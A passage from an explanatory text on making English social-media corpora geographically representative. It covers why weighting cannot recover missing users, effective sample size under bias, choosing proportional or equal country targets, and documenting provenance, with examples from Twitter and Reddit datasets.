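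Balancing also can't recover the language of users who don't share their location. If people in Lagos who leave their profile location empty use more Pidgin than those who fill it in, giving extra weight to those who fill it in won't supply the missing Pidgin. *TED-On* (2019), a guide to errors in research on online behaviour, makes a similar criticism of a health study that weighted its Twitter users. The weights didn't correct for excluding everyone who hadn't enabled geotagging.

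The effective sample size doesn't reveal such problems, because it measures only precision. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, notes that the usual formula assumes the weights are unrelated to what the researcher is measuring. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) instead defines effective sample size as the size of the random sample that would have the same total error, including bias.

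If 30 percent of users hold some attitude, and a corpus's estimate is off by 5 percentage points because users who don't post differ from those who do, the estimate's squared error is at least 0.05², or 0.0025. A random sample of *m* users has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ *m*, which equals 0.0025 when *m* is 84. An estimate from a billion tweets with this bias would therefore be no more accurate than one from 84 randomly chosen users.

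### Choosing the target

The 20 percent target in the example was arbitrary, but real teams have to justify theirs. According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), people call data "representative" when it is proportional to a population, when it represents groups equally, or when it has enough examples of every group for accurate predictions. The table applies three possible targets to a corpus from four countries, using the earlier figures for X's advertising audience and for English speakers.

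| Country | Proportional to X's audience | Proportional to English speakers | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 51% | 25% |
| India | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 12% | 11% | 25% |
| Nigeria | 6% | 17% | 25% |

A team that could collect 10,000 labels would use about 600 of them for Nigerian tweets under the first target, 1,700 under the second and 2,500 under the third.

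*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) favours matching the target population when the aim is the lowest average error. For a moderation tool on X, the obvious target population is the platform's users. Nigerians are a small share of those users, so the tool can work badly in Nigeria and still have a low average error. Its poor performance may also discourage Nigerians from using X, and the next corpus matched to the platform's users would then include a smaller share of them.

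For a dictionary or general language model, English speakers are a better target than one platform's users, because people use these tools far beyond that platform. But even a corpus that matched the world's English speakers perfectly would not guarantee that a model works well in any particular country. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, likewise argues that a medical sample that represents one population well does not show how a model will perform in another.

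Alloula and colleagues found that a model needs more examples from some groups than from others, so equal numbers of examples from each country are only a first guess at what will make a model equally accurate everywhere. A team that wants equal accuracy should test the model in each country and label its next examples from the countries where the model does worst.

The disagreement matters less for test data than for training data. If a test set has several hundred tweets from every country and its creators publish a score for each country, users can weight the scores to match the places where they plan to deploy the system. A training set can't suit every place at once, because the model learns from all the examples together.

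A team could balance a corpus by what its texts are about as well as by where they come from. In *Dataset Geography*, Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2022) use software that recognises names and links them to known people and places, then assess whether the dataset fits its speakers' likely needs. By this measure, thousands of tweets from Nairobi about American elections would do little for Kenyans who want a system that understands Kenyan politics.

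### Recording where the text came from

A team can't calculate a region's weight without knowing its share of the corpus, so a corpus with no record of where its texts came from is very hard to rebalance. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* advises dataset creators to state their sampling method, purpose, target population and known limits. For tweets, a useful record would also include country totals, the location fields used and the number of tweets each filter removed. Dunn and Adams publish country shares even for the 24 languages in which they found too little text to balance.

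Srirag and colleagues also asked an Indian and a British annotator to guess the variety of English in 300 BESSTIE texts. Chance-corrected agreement with the recorded country was 0.41 for the Indian annotator and 0.34 for the British annotator, so a text's country is often hard to tell from its wording. The researchers had excluded reviews of tourist attractions, to avoid ones written by visitors, and reviews that a language identifier rated less than 98 percent likely to be English. The language filter may have removed some of the most distinctively Indian reviews.

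Documentation needs checking too. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) introduces a corpus of 601 Indian, 539 American, 261 Singaporean and 89 Nigerian texts. It states that every text contains at least one expression typical of a particular culture, but counts only 624 such expressions in all 1,490 texts. Even if none were in the American texts, there would be too few for each of the other 951 to contain one. Users of the corpus need to know which statement is right, because choosing texts for their local expressions would make Nigerian English look more distinctive than it is.

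When a corpus doesn't record where its text came from, researchers can sometimes reconstruct part of that information. Nayeem and Rafiei searched for American and British forms in the six collections of pretraining text and in 21 public datasets used in later stages of training. This method can't distinguish a Nigerian who uses British spelling from a Briton.

### Collections from 2025 and 2026

*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) cites an audit of public AI training data by Longpre and colleagues, which found that relative geographical representation had not improved significantly since 2013. Dataset creators at African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the text and recordings. The audit counted where dataset creators work, which can differ from where the content comes from, as when a team in London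 collects Kenyan posts.

For some countries, far more text is now available than Twitter provided. For his study of New Zealand English, Wong collected 4.26 billion words from Reddit, over 500 times as many as Dunn's collection has in New Zealand tweets. People from elsewhere also post in these forums, so the total overstates how much New Zealanders wrote.

Wong (2026), in *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects*, extends the approach to forums about twelve countries, six in the inner circle and six in the outer. The resulting corpus is far from even. The Philippine forum has about 29 times as many comments as the Kenyan one, and the Canadian forum about 180 times as many as the American one. The American forum, r/usa, is the smallest of the twelve, probably because Americans can discuss their country almost anywhere on Reddit.

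Wong tested the corpus by checking where words listed as typical of each inner-circle country were most common. In posts that open a discussion, all six sets of words were most common in the matching country's forum, but in comments this was true only of the Irish, Australian and Canadian sets. There, the New Zealand words were most common in the Philippine forum, because "mo", "pa" and "po" are on the New Zealand list and are also everyday words in Tagalog. A program that located users by such words would wrongly place many Philippine users in New Zealand.
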